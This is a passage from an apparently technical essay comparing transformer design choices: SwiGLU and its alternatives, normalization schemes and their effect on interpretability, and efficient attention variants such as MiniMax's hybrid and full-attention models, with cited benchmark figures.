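LLaMA's success seems to have made SwiGLU the standard choice. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up feed-forward layers, calls it the most widely adopted gated variant and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Newer reports often treat it as a default. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model inspired by Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma. It explains its departures from those designs by experiments on numerical stability and the need for exactly reproducible results, but for SwiGLU it only cites Shazeer's paper.

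The success of models that use SwiGLU is weak evidence for it. Sebastian Raschka points out in an explainer on the layer that comparisons between complete models can't show that it caused any particular improvement, because normalization, attention, data and scale changed at the same time.

### Why SwiGLU and not GEGLU

GEGLU was at least as good as SwiGLU in Shazeer's pretraining runs, yet far fewer models use it. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) compared activation functions inside a modified gated layer in small models, and neither GELU nor Swish was clearly better. The GELU version had the highest average zero-shot accuracy, 46.74%, while the Swish version had the lowest perplexity, 23.9.

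Swish takes slightly less computation than GELU. In *Deriving Activation Functions via Integration*, Huang (2024) counts one exponential for Swish and two for the usual approximation of GELU. But matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in a feed-forward layer. When Huang timed ungated 1.1-billion-parameter models, a training step took 540 milliseconds with Swish and 544 with GELU, a difference of less than 1% that hardly explains the outcome.

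The most likely explanation for SwiGLU's spread is copying. Google used it in PaLM, Meta adopted it from PaLM for LLaMA, and many later developers started from LLaMA's design. The main exception, Gemma 3, fits this account because Google has its own line of models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU, and Queiruga's *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) counts Gemma among the models with gated layers. Its feed-forward layer is therefore a GEGLU.

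If this is right, labs used performance to narrow the choice to a few good layers, then followed precedent in picking one of them. Labs might then not adopt an analyzable layer that only matched SwiGLU's performance until a famous model had used it.

### Squared ReLU, xIELU and clamped SwiGLU

Some developers have still moved away from standard SwiGLU, and their models are in public use:

| Released models | Feed-forward layer | Weight matrices |
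|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral | SwiGLU | 3 |
| Gemma 3 | GEGLU | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | SwiGLU with clamping and a residual connection | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SwiGLU with clamping | 3 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | Squared ReLU | 2 |
| Apertus 8B and 70B | xIELU | 2 |

**Squared ReLU** comes from So and colleagues' 2021 work on Primer, a modified transformer. It sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. Huang notes that it equals a ReGLU whose two input matrices are identical, since ReLU(z) · z = ReLU(z)². A developer can therefore think of it as a gated layer that drops one input matrix and uses those weights for extra hidden units.

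NVIDIA uses squared ReLU in Nemotron-3, but two of its researchers found that SwiGLU worked better in a variant of the model that rescales its weight and activation vectors to length one. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compares the two functions at six model sizes. SwiGLU had the lower training loss at every size, by 0.0083 nats at 1 billion total parameters and 0.0146 at 30 billion.

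These small gaps correspond to a good deal of compute. On the researchers' estimated scaling curve, loss falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁴, where C is training compute, so lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that SwiGLU's 1% advantage is equivalent to 20–25% faster pretraining. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, which left a net gain of 15–20%, and they recommend it as the standard for their recipe. If the same curve applied to Shazeer's much smaller models, which is far from certain, the bilinear layer's deficit of 0.012 nats would correspond to about 14% more compute.

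Huang got the opposite ranking. In Llama-style models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 126 billion tokens, the final loss was 2.353 for SwiGLU and 2.337 for squared ReLU, each give or take 0.004. Squared ReLU was also faster, at 534 milliseconds a step against 549. But in Huang's shorter tests, on 4 billion tokens, SwiGLU was ahead by about 0.03 nats. The short and long tests also differed in batch size and learning-rate schedule, so training length may not explain the reversal. Still, a developer who ran only the short test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the long one. NVIDIA's test differs from Huang's in architecture, optimizer and data, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

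**xIELU** is Huang's own design. It extends squared ReLU so that negative inputs also carry a signal:

xIELU(z) = αₚz² + 0.5z, if z > 0

xIELU(z) = αₙ(eᶻ − 1) − αₙz + 0.5z, if z ≤ 0

Training sets the two numbers αₚ and αₙ separately for each layer. In Huang's long test, xIELU reached a loss of 2.323, lower than both of the others. Apertus, a pair of open models from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center, then used it. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that replacing SwiGLU with xIELU in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the loss from 2.037 to 1.997, the largest gain from any single change they tested. They widened the hidden layer from 8,192 to 12,288 units to make up for the missing matrix.

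Apertus is a clear case of a developer leaving the default because of a measurement. It probably helped that Huang was on the core team. The change also required extra work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that xIELU broke the tool that compiles the model for the GPUs in some software versions, so the run could not start. Engineers at the supercomputing center had to write a custom GPU program for the function, which they later made about 20% faster. Anyone who adopts an unusual layer, including a lab that chooses one for ease of analysis, can expect extra work like this, which a comparison at matched compute doesn't measure.

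**Clamped SwiGLU** limits the size of the numbers in the gate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions the clamping in a footnote, calls the implementation "unconventional" and gives no reason for it. DeepSeek (2026) gives a reason in its report on DeepSeek-V4. Its training runs had sudden jumps in loss, which the team linked to extreme values in the feed-forward layers. Throughout the training of both V4 models, it kept Vh between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product could exceed 100 in size. DeepSeek reports that this removed the extreme values without hurting performance. It also changed how the models route tokens to experts, so the clamp may not be the only reason the runs were stable.

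The trouble arises because Swish(z) is almost equal to z when z is large, so SwiGLU behaves like z² when both projections are large. If both equal 100, the product is about 10,000. In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), from Ant Group's Ling team, explain that such values can exceed the range of the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that developers now use to save compute. Their SwiGLU model trained smoothly with 16-bit numbers but had loss spikes with 8-bit ones. Clamping delayed the spikes but didn't prevent them. Their replacement, PowLU, grows more slowly and turns two inputs of 100 into about 350. It prevented the spikes, though it raised the loss by 0.002 nats in a small model. DeepSeek had more success with clamping, possibly because it clamped from the start, whereas the Ling team introduced both clamping and PowLU partway through a run.

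SwiGLU is probably not the best possible layer, even on loss alone. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) compares it with layers that are only partly gated, in 11 mixture-of-experts models of up to about a billion parameters. The partly gated layers had 0.30% to 1.65% lower perplexity in all 11, a difference in loss of at most about 0.017 nats. In a test on different data, they did slightly worse than SwiGLU at the smallest model size.

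### Why multiplication might help

Six years after Shazeer's joke, Queiruga offered a mathematical answer to it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Consider the task of reproducing a smooth curve f(x) between 0 and 1 with a single feed-forward layer. Each ReLU unit switches on at some value of x, so n units can divide the interval into pieces of width h = 1/n. Within a piece, the output of an ordinary ReLU layer is a straight line. A gated unit contributes

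ReLU(Gx + g) · (Ux + u)

which, when the unit is on, equals GUx² + (gU + Gu)x + gu. The output within each piece is now a parabola.

A straight line can match a curve at both ends of a piece but misses its bend, which leaves an error in proportion to h². A parabola can match the bend too, and the remaining error is in proportion to h³. The number of parameters P grows in proportion to n, so

error ∝ P⁻² for ungated layers

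error ∝ P⁻³ for gated layers

Doubling the parameters cuts the error to a quarter in an ordinary layer and to an eighth in a gated one, so the error scales as the parameter count to the power −2 and −3 respectively. Queiruga checked this by training layers with up to 50 units on one curve, and measured exponents of −2.18 and −3.12.

This fits some of the evidence from language models. In Shazeer's table, the original GLU had the smallest gain of the gated layers. Its sigmoid levels off at 1, so for large inputs the layer no longer multiplies two growing quantities. Squared ReLU and xIELU, the two ungated functions that developers have adopted in place of SwiGLU, both contain a square.

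But the result is about smooth curves in one dimension, and Queiruga acknowledges its limits. The exponents shrink roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions. On a synthetic problem with five inputs, they were −0.55 and −1.00. On a dataset of California house prices with eight inputs, both were −0.09, so the advantage disappeared. A feed-forward layer in a language model has thousands of inputs. If the same rule held, both exponents would be close to zero, unless the layer's task depends on only a few directions at a time. The target may not be smooth either, since turning "France" and "capital" into "Paris" is more like looking up an entry in a table than tracing a curve.

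The bilinear layer is a further problem for this explanation. It beat every ungated layer and the original GLU in Shazeer's table, but by this reasoning it should have been the worst. Its units never switch off, so they don't divide the interval into pieces. In one dimension, a sum of any number of its units is still a single parabola, so adding units doesn't reduce the error. Stacking layers would help, since each one squares the output of those before it, but the derivation covers only one layer.

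Raschka suggests a simpler reason, that a gate lets one learned feature control how much another contributes. A bilinear layer can do this because it multiplies features together. Squared ReLU can too, since (a + b)² contains the product 2ab. Nobody has shown that this causes the improvement in language models, and it doesn't predict how large the improvement should be.

If Queiruga's account is right, the advantage of gated layers over plain ReLU should grow with model size, which researchers could check on text. Shazeer's experiment can't test this because all the models were the same size. NVIDIA did find that the gap between gated layers and squared ReLU widened from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, but squared ReLU also produces parabolas, so by this theory that gap should not have widened.

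## Normalization: what stabilizes training and what it does to analysis

Normalization meets a more basic need than SwiGLU, which developers adopted to lower the loss. Without normalization, deep transformers tend to fail in training. But it also makes the model harder to analyze, because it adds a division in every layer that ties each part of the model to all the others.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

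The 2017 transformer used LayerNorm, which works on one token's vector x at a time. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. Two learned vectors, γ and β, then rescale and shift each coordinate:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊗ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and the shift, and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊗ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

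The vector x = (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so LayerNorm with every entry of γ equal to 1 and of β equal to 0 gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The root mean square of x is 3.70, so RMSNorm with the same γ gives (0.27, 0.54, 1.62). Doubling all three entries changes neither output. Adding 10 to each entry leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged but changes RMSNorm's to (0.83, 0.91, 1.21).

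In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) hypothesized that the only property of LayerNorm that matters is its insensitivity to doubling the inputs. They wanted a faster method. In one recurrent translation model, 1,000 training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm, and the translations were about equally good. Across all their models, RMSNorm saved between 7% and 64% of the time. The saving is probably smaller in a large transformer, which spends most of its time on matrix multiplication.

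Other researchers later confirmed that RMSNorm doesn't hurt model quality. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tried dozens of published changes in Google's T5 code. Most didn't help, but RMSNorm improved both the results and the training speed. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports losses of 3.631 for LayerNorm and 3.635 for RMSNorm in a test with 64-million-parameter models. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use RMSNorm.

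The switch hardly affected analysis, because analysts can fold the subtraction into the neighboring weights, as Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. The division is the hard part, and both versions have it.

### Before or after each layer

The original transformer normalized after each addition to the residual stream, an arrangement called post-norm. Most later models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy that each layer reads. If F is an attention or feed-forward layer, the two are

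post-norm: x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x))

A pre-norm model also normalizes once more before the final matrix.

Post-norm models need a warm-up, in which training starts with tiny steps and slowly increases them. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced this to the gradients, the numbers that tell training how far to move each weight:

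1. Training computes gradients backward from the loss. A gradient that passes back through LayerNorm shrinks in proportion to the length of the vector that LayerNorm received.
2. In a post-norm model, that vector is about equally long in every block, because the previous LayerNorm has just reset it. The gradients in the last block therefore stay large however deep the model is, while those in earlier blocks tend to be smaller.
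3. In a pre-norm model nothing resets the stream, so it gets longer as layers add to it. When training starts, its expected squared length after l blocks is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d, where d is the number of entries. The final LayerNorm receives this long vector and shrinks the gradients by a factor of about √L in a model with L blocks. They are also about the same size in every block.

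At the start of training, large gradients combined with full-size steps destabilize the last layers of a post-norm model. In German-to-English translation, Xiong and colleagues' post-norm model scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, after a warm-up of 4,000 steps. It scored 8.45 without a warm-up, and with 500 warm-up steps it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. The pre-norm model reached about 34 with no warm-up, and after 9 passes through the data it was nearly as good as the post-norm model after 15.

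The proof covers only the start of training in a simplified model with uniform attention, but measurements on ordinary models agreed with it. When Xiong and colleagues increased the depth from 6 to 14 layers, the gradient in the last feed-forward layer stayed near 1.6 with post-norm and fell with pre-norm.

Narang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that current implementations had "unanimously adopted" pre-norm. That choice may have reduced model quality somewhat. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm models often diverge, but usually outperform pre-norm ones if training succeeds. So developers will accept a somewhat worse model to gain another property, at least when that property protects them from losing an entire training run.

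Pre-norm also made transformers easier to analyze. In a post-norm model, every LayerNorm rescales the combined output of all earlier layers, so the final vector is not a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Pre-norm doesn't rescale the residual stream until the end. Developers chose it to stabilize training, but it is what lets an analyst split the score for "Paris" into contributions from heads and layers.

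### Normalizing outputs, queries and keys

Large pre-norm models can still become unstable, and labs have added more normalization to prevent it. Google's Gemma 2 normalizes what each layer writes as well as what it reads:

x ← x + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(x)))

Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and feedforward layer. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report, gives the purpose as "to stabilize training" but includes no ablation of the change. Gemma 3 kept this arrangement. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the output of each layer.

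In a controlled test at Tencent, normalizing on both sides raised a 1.2-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 0.5 percentage points (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*). The gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of designs tested. HybridNorm, which mixes pre-norm and post-norm, did better at that size but failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

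Query-key normalization deals with attention scores, which depend on the dot product of a query q and a key k:

q · k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The lengths ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ can grow during training. Suppose a head compares two tokens whose cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. If the lengths multiply these by 10, the scores are 5 and 4, and the softmax gives the tokens weights of 73% and 27%. If the lengths multiply them by 100, the scores are 50 and 40, and the first token gets more than 99.99%. The head then has almost no gradient to learn from. Query-key normalization applies RMSNorm to every query and key before the dot product, so that, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) explains, the learned γ vectors set the lengths instead.

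Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it, and give stability as the reason. They also trained closely matched models with and without it:

| Parameters | Validation loss without | Validation loss with |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 |
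| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 |

The improvement in loss from query-key normalization disappears by 760 million parameters, and the models without it also trained to the end. Zhao and colleagues measured a 0.5-point gain in accuracy, which was again not significant after correction. For a large model, query-key normalization looks more like a precaution against unstable training than a way to improve performance.

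Query-key normalization also discards the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. A long key makes a token more prominent to every query, and a long query makes a head more selective. When Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths between sequences, the loss rose by 0.188 nats in a standard 190-million-parameter model but by only 0.00012 in the model with query-key normalization, because almost nothing in it depended on those lengths. Their alternative passes the input through sines and cosines, which stay bounded but still change when the input gets longer. It had a lower validation loss at all five model sizes, including 2.86 at 7 billion parameters.

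### Capping the scores

Gemma 2 limited its attention scores directly:

score ← 50 · tanh(score/50)

Capping attention scores at 50 turns a score of 10 into 9.9 and a score of 100 into 48.2. *Gemma 2* applies a similar cap of 30 to the final scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. It describes the caps without giving a reason or an ablation, though their obvious purpose is to keep scores from growing out of control. In the Tencent test, capping the attention scores made no difference beyond the noise.

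Google dropped the attention cap in Gemma 3 and used query-key normalization instead. One possible reason is that normalization takes less computation. In a text of 8,000 tokens, each head has about 32 million scores to cap but only 16,000 queries and keys to normalize.

The cap on Gemma 2's final scores made the model harder to analyze. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests a formula that predicts the largest effect an intervention on a model's internals can have on its output. The predictions were off by a median of 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap and by 28% in Gemma 2. The cap accounted for most of the difference. The formula assumes that the output responds roughly in proportion to the intervention, but the tanh function used for the cap flattens large scores.

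### Why the division hinders analysis

Suppose one head writes (0, 0, 3) to the residual stream and everything else in the model adds up to (3, 0, 0). The stream is (3, 0, 3), its root mean square is 2.45, and RMSNorm gives (1.22, 0, 1.22). If the rest of the model writes (12, 0, 0) instead, the head's output is the same, but the third coordinate after RMSNorm is only 0.42. The head has about a third of its former effect because the rest of the model wrote a larger number to a different coordinate.

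Direct logit attribution, the usual way to measure a head's contribution to the output, treats the divisor as fixed. In the first case it credits the head with (0, 0, 1.22). If we remove the head, the stream becomes (3, 0, 0), and RMSNorm gives (1.73, 0, 0). The head's real effect was therefore (−0.51, 0, 1.22). It lowered the first coordinate by making the whole vector longer, even though it wrote nothing there.

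Heimersheim lists three problems that follow from this. A direction in the stream doesn't translate directly into a change in the output. A circuit, meaning a path through a few components, is hard to isolate because every component affects the divisor for nearly everything downstream. It is also unclear whether models use the division to perform computation. Analysts mostly make do by approximating the divisor as constant.

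Newer normalization schemes divide activations at more points in the model. If a model normalizes the output of its attention layers, each head's contribution already depends on the layer's other heads when it reaches the residual stream. SoLU, an activation function designed to make models easier to analyze, comes with an extra LayerNorm.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim tested whether a finished model could do without the division. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, σ varies little from token to token, except at the first token and the markers between documents, so a constant might be able to replace it. Making this change everywhere at once broke the model, so Heimersheim replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each step to let it adjust. The process took 500 million tokens and about two hours on one GPU.

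Removing LayerNorm raised the model's loss on the Pile, a broad collection of text, by 0.05 nats compared with a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million, and writes that "we would not expect a production model to remove LN layers".

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an extra penalty during training that kept the vectors at different positions similar in size. In this table, the increase is relative to the better of two models with LayerNorm, the original and a copy with the same amount of extra training:

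| Model | Increase in loss on web text | Increase in loss on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap, which is about 1% of the loss for GPT-2 XL. On the scaling curve that Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimated for NVIDIA's models, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute, though that curve may not apply to a model as old as GPT-2.

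The filtered Pile averages exclude sequences with tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in the web text used for the extra training. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences.

Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. In GPT-2 Small, the method missed the true effect of attention heads by 49% on average with LayerNorm and had zero error without it, because the path to the output was then linear. But Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a fast method for estimating how replacing an activation inside the model would change its output. That method's errors, which many researchers had blamed on LayerNorm, probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts, such as attention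 and the activation functions.

The experiment also showed that GPT-2 uses the division to reduce its confidence. A few "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer have large output weights but affect all the token scores about equally. They make the stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the probabilities become less extreme. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, disabling these neurons had no effect, and the model was more confident than the original. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) finds that without the last normalization, training keeps pushing the scores up, because greater confidence in correct predictions always lowers the loss.

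A lab could in principle deploy the ordinary model and analyze a copy without LayerNorm. The deployed model would avoid the higher loss, but the copy differs somewhat from the original. For example, the share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Heimersheim doesn't know whether findings about such a copy would apply to the original, but thinks they might.

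### Transformers without normalization

Another approach is to train without normalization from the beginning. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that if one plots LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs for many tokens together, the points in the deeper layers form an S-shaped curve. They replaced normalization with a function of that shape, Dynamic Tanh:

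DyT(x) = γ ⊗ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number for the layer. The function acts on each coordinate separately and never computes the size of the vector.

Zhu and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, trained LLaMA-style models on 200 billion tokens each. The final losses were 1.60 with Dynamic Tanh and 1.59 with RMSNorm at 7 billion parameters, and 1.54 and 1.53 at 13 billion. At 34 and 70 billion, the two methods had equal losses. Dynamic Tanh cut the time for a training step of the 7-billion-parameter model by 8%. Its main drawback was that language models needed a carefully chosen starting value for α, and the best value depended on the model's width. For the attention layers, it was 0.8 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

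Results from other groups are less encouraging. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Dynamic Tanh beat LayerNorm on a small model trained on only a million tokens, where its bounded output prevented some memorization. On 118 million tokens it did much worse, with a loss of 4.31 against LayerNorm's 3.63. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) warns that Dynamic Tanh has no guarantee of stability at scale, and proposes a version that adjusts to each token's statistics. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched through many S-shaped functions and chose Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where s is a learned shift. Derf beat LayerNorm on images, speech and DNA. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 it only tied LayerNorm, at a loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97.

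These designs wouldn't necessarily help analysts. Dynamic Tanh removes the shared divisor, so a large number in one coordinate no longer shrinks the others. But for a fixed input, it in effect multiplies each coordinate by a different number, whereas RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector by one number, apart from γ. Baroni and colleagues object that Dynamic Tanh is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands, and they prefer a purely linear replacement.

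No leading lab appears to have adopted Dynamic Tanh or a successor. The major open-weight families still use RMSNorm, even though Dynamic Tanh has been public since March 2025, matched RMSNorm at 70 billion parameters and ran faster at 7 billion. Labs may have good reason to be cautious, since the tests used 200 billion tokens, a short run by current standards, and an instability that appears late in a long run is expensive. An analyzable design with the same loss as a standard one would face the same caution, and it might not offer an 8% speedup.

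## Attention: variants adopted, dropped and brought back

Labs have been slow to give up normalization, but they replace attention often, and the Chinese developer MiniMax has changed course on it twice since 2025. Labs make most of these changes because attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, and they want models that can work through a whole codebase or a task with hundreds of steps.

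### What a long text costs

In full attention, every token compares its query with the key of every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give the cost of one layer as

operations = 2 × H × d × N²

where H is the number of query heads, d is the length of each query and N is the number of tokens. Their test model has 41 layers with 64 query heads each, d is 128, and each token uses about 6 billion weights. Multiplying by those weights takes about two operations per weight per token, which grows only in proportion to N. The two costs are equal at about 18,000 tokens. At a million tokens, comparing tokens takes about 56 times as much computation as all the multiplications by weights.

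The other cost is memory. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them every time would be wasteful, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. If every query head in the test model had its own keys and values, at two bytes per number, each token would need

2 × 64 heads × 128 × 41 layers × 2 bytes = 1.34 megabytes

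The cache for a million tokens would need 1.34 terabytes of memory, but a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has only 0.64. The model would also have to read the whole cache again for every token it generated, so generation slows down as the text gets longer.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Lai and colleagues' model in fact has only 4 key-value heads, each of which serves 16 query heads. This arrangement is grouped-query attention, and it reduces the cache to

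2 × 4 heads × 128 × 41 layers × 2 bytes = 84 kilobytes per token

or 84 gigabytes for a million tokens. Ainslie and others at Google introduced it in 2023 to make writing faster. They converted a trained T5 model using 5% of its original training compute, and the version with eight key-value heads was nearly as good as the original and nearly as fast as a version with only one. Most open models now use grouped-query attention. It saves memory but no comparisons, because all 64 query heads still score every earlier token.

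DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the cache instead. For each token, the layer computes one short vector c and stores only that. It can recover every head's key and value from c with learned matrices:

key = W_K c

value = W_V c

The dot product of q with W_K c equals the dot product of W_Kᵀq with c, so the model can apply the matrix to the query once and compare the result directly with the stored vectors, without rebuilding the keys. A small additional key carries information about position. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 1,024 for the grouped-query model above. When DeepSeek introduced the design in 2024, it reported that its new model's cache was 93% smaller than its previous model's. In its ablations, latent attention also beat full multi-head attention on most benchmarks.

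### Sliding windows

A sliding-window layer lets each token read only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024, a layer of the grouped-query model would store 2 megabytes however long the text was, instead of 2 gigabytes at a million tokens. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, moving up to one window per layer, but it may be lost at each step. Developers therefore mix windowed layers with some full-attention layers, as OpenAI did in gpt-oss and Google did in Gemma.

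Developers disagree about how much mixing windowed and full attention layers reduces quality. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, acknowledges that very small windows or too few full attention layers can make a model perform worse, especially on long texts. But it reports that with a small addition, a learned attention sink, Xiaomi's mixed models matched or beat models with full attention in every layer. MiniMax also tried mixed models but rejected them.

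### Linear attention and MiniMax's first hybrid

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Without the softmax, attention is a plain product of three matrices, and the order of multiplication is free:

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The left side builds an N × N table of scores. The right side builds a d × d matrix, whose size doesn't depend on N. A model that reads from left to right can update this matrix token by token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for lightning attention, MiniMax's version, as

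Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where γ is a fixed number slightly below 1 that makes old tokens fade. The output is Sₜqₜ. When d is 128, S holds 16,384 numbers, the same as the keys and values of just 64 tokens.

Linear attention's weakness is retrieval. Suppose a query has a score of 10 with the one token it needs and a score of 1 with each of a thousand others. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the right token gets 89% of the weight. Linear attention uses the scores as they are, so the right token gets 1%.

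MiniMax saw this in its own tests. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), models with only lightning attention did about as well as ordinary ones on most tasks but poorly at finding one fact hidden in a long text. The developers' solution was a hybrid in which every eighth layer used softmax attention. They wanted to match the leading commercial models with a context ten times longer, and their ablations favored the hybrid:

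- At 3 billion parameters, it scored 98.0 on the hidden-fact test. The best of three sliding-window hybrids scored 57.9.
- In a 28-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on a trillion tokens, it beat full attention on six of eight benchmarks, including 32.2 against 28.2 on a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH.
- On fitted scaling curves it had a lower loss than full attention for the same compute. Its loss fell as C⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶³ and that of full attention as C⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁹⁸, so its lead would shrink with scale, but the curves cross far beyond any size MiniMax tested.

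*MiniMax-01* also suggests that a hybrid might retrieve better than full attention because its linear layers carry a larger running state. This comparison leaves out the keys and values that a softmax layer stores and can reread.

MiniMax built a 456-billion-parameter model on this design in January 2025 and turned it into a reasoning model, M1, in June. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that generating 100,000 tokens took about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 needed. This also made reinforcement learning cheaper, since a model spends much of that stage generating text. The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

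### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax's M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. After many people asked why, Sun, the head of pretraining, answered publicly in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun writes that users care about quality, speed and price, and that "Quality is non-negotiable". MiniMax had not found a more efficient form of attention that reliably matched full attention across reasoning, coding and agent tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report released in May, gives largely the same reasons and includes some of the data.

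In larger models, the linear hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts from different places. MiniMax devised a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it missed.

The hybrid's weaknesses had not shown up on the standard benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU, BBH and MATH, where it looked as good as full attention. Sun considers evaluation a bigger obstacle than the design of the attention layer. Harder tasks need far more compute to distinguish a real difference from noise, which is a problem when the new design is meant to save compute.

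Numerical precision was another problem. During M1's reinforcement learning, the software that generated text and the software that trained on it computed noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, and the model stopped improving. MiniMax traced this to very large activations in the final layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there. The same problem had not appeared in smaller models with softmax attention. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding because it keeps adding to one running matrix. This matters because low-precision numbers are a main source of savings when a company serves a model.

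The infrastructure for linear attention is less mature than that for full attention, which engineers have spent years making fast. Many linear designs leave GPUs waiting for data even in training. They also work poorly with prefix caching and speculative decoding, two standard techniques. In prefix caching, a server stores the keys and values for the beginning of a text, such as a long set of instructions, and reuses them in other requests. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. With a key-value cache, the server can cut the text off at any token or delete rejected ones. Linear attention blends the tokens into a running matrix, so the server must save copies of the matrix along the way. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that these are limits of current software and that other efficient designs need not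 share them, and Sun thought they "seem solvable".

The M2 report's published comparison is about sliding windows, so outsiders have to take the linear hybrid's deficits on MiniMax's word. For the windows, the evidence is good. MiniMax continued training models with various mixes of windowed and full layers, on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared them with full attention:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
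|---|---|---|
| *Before fine-tuning* | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language using material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| *After fine-tuning* | | |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
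| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |

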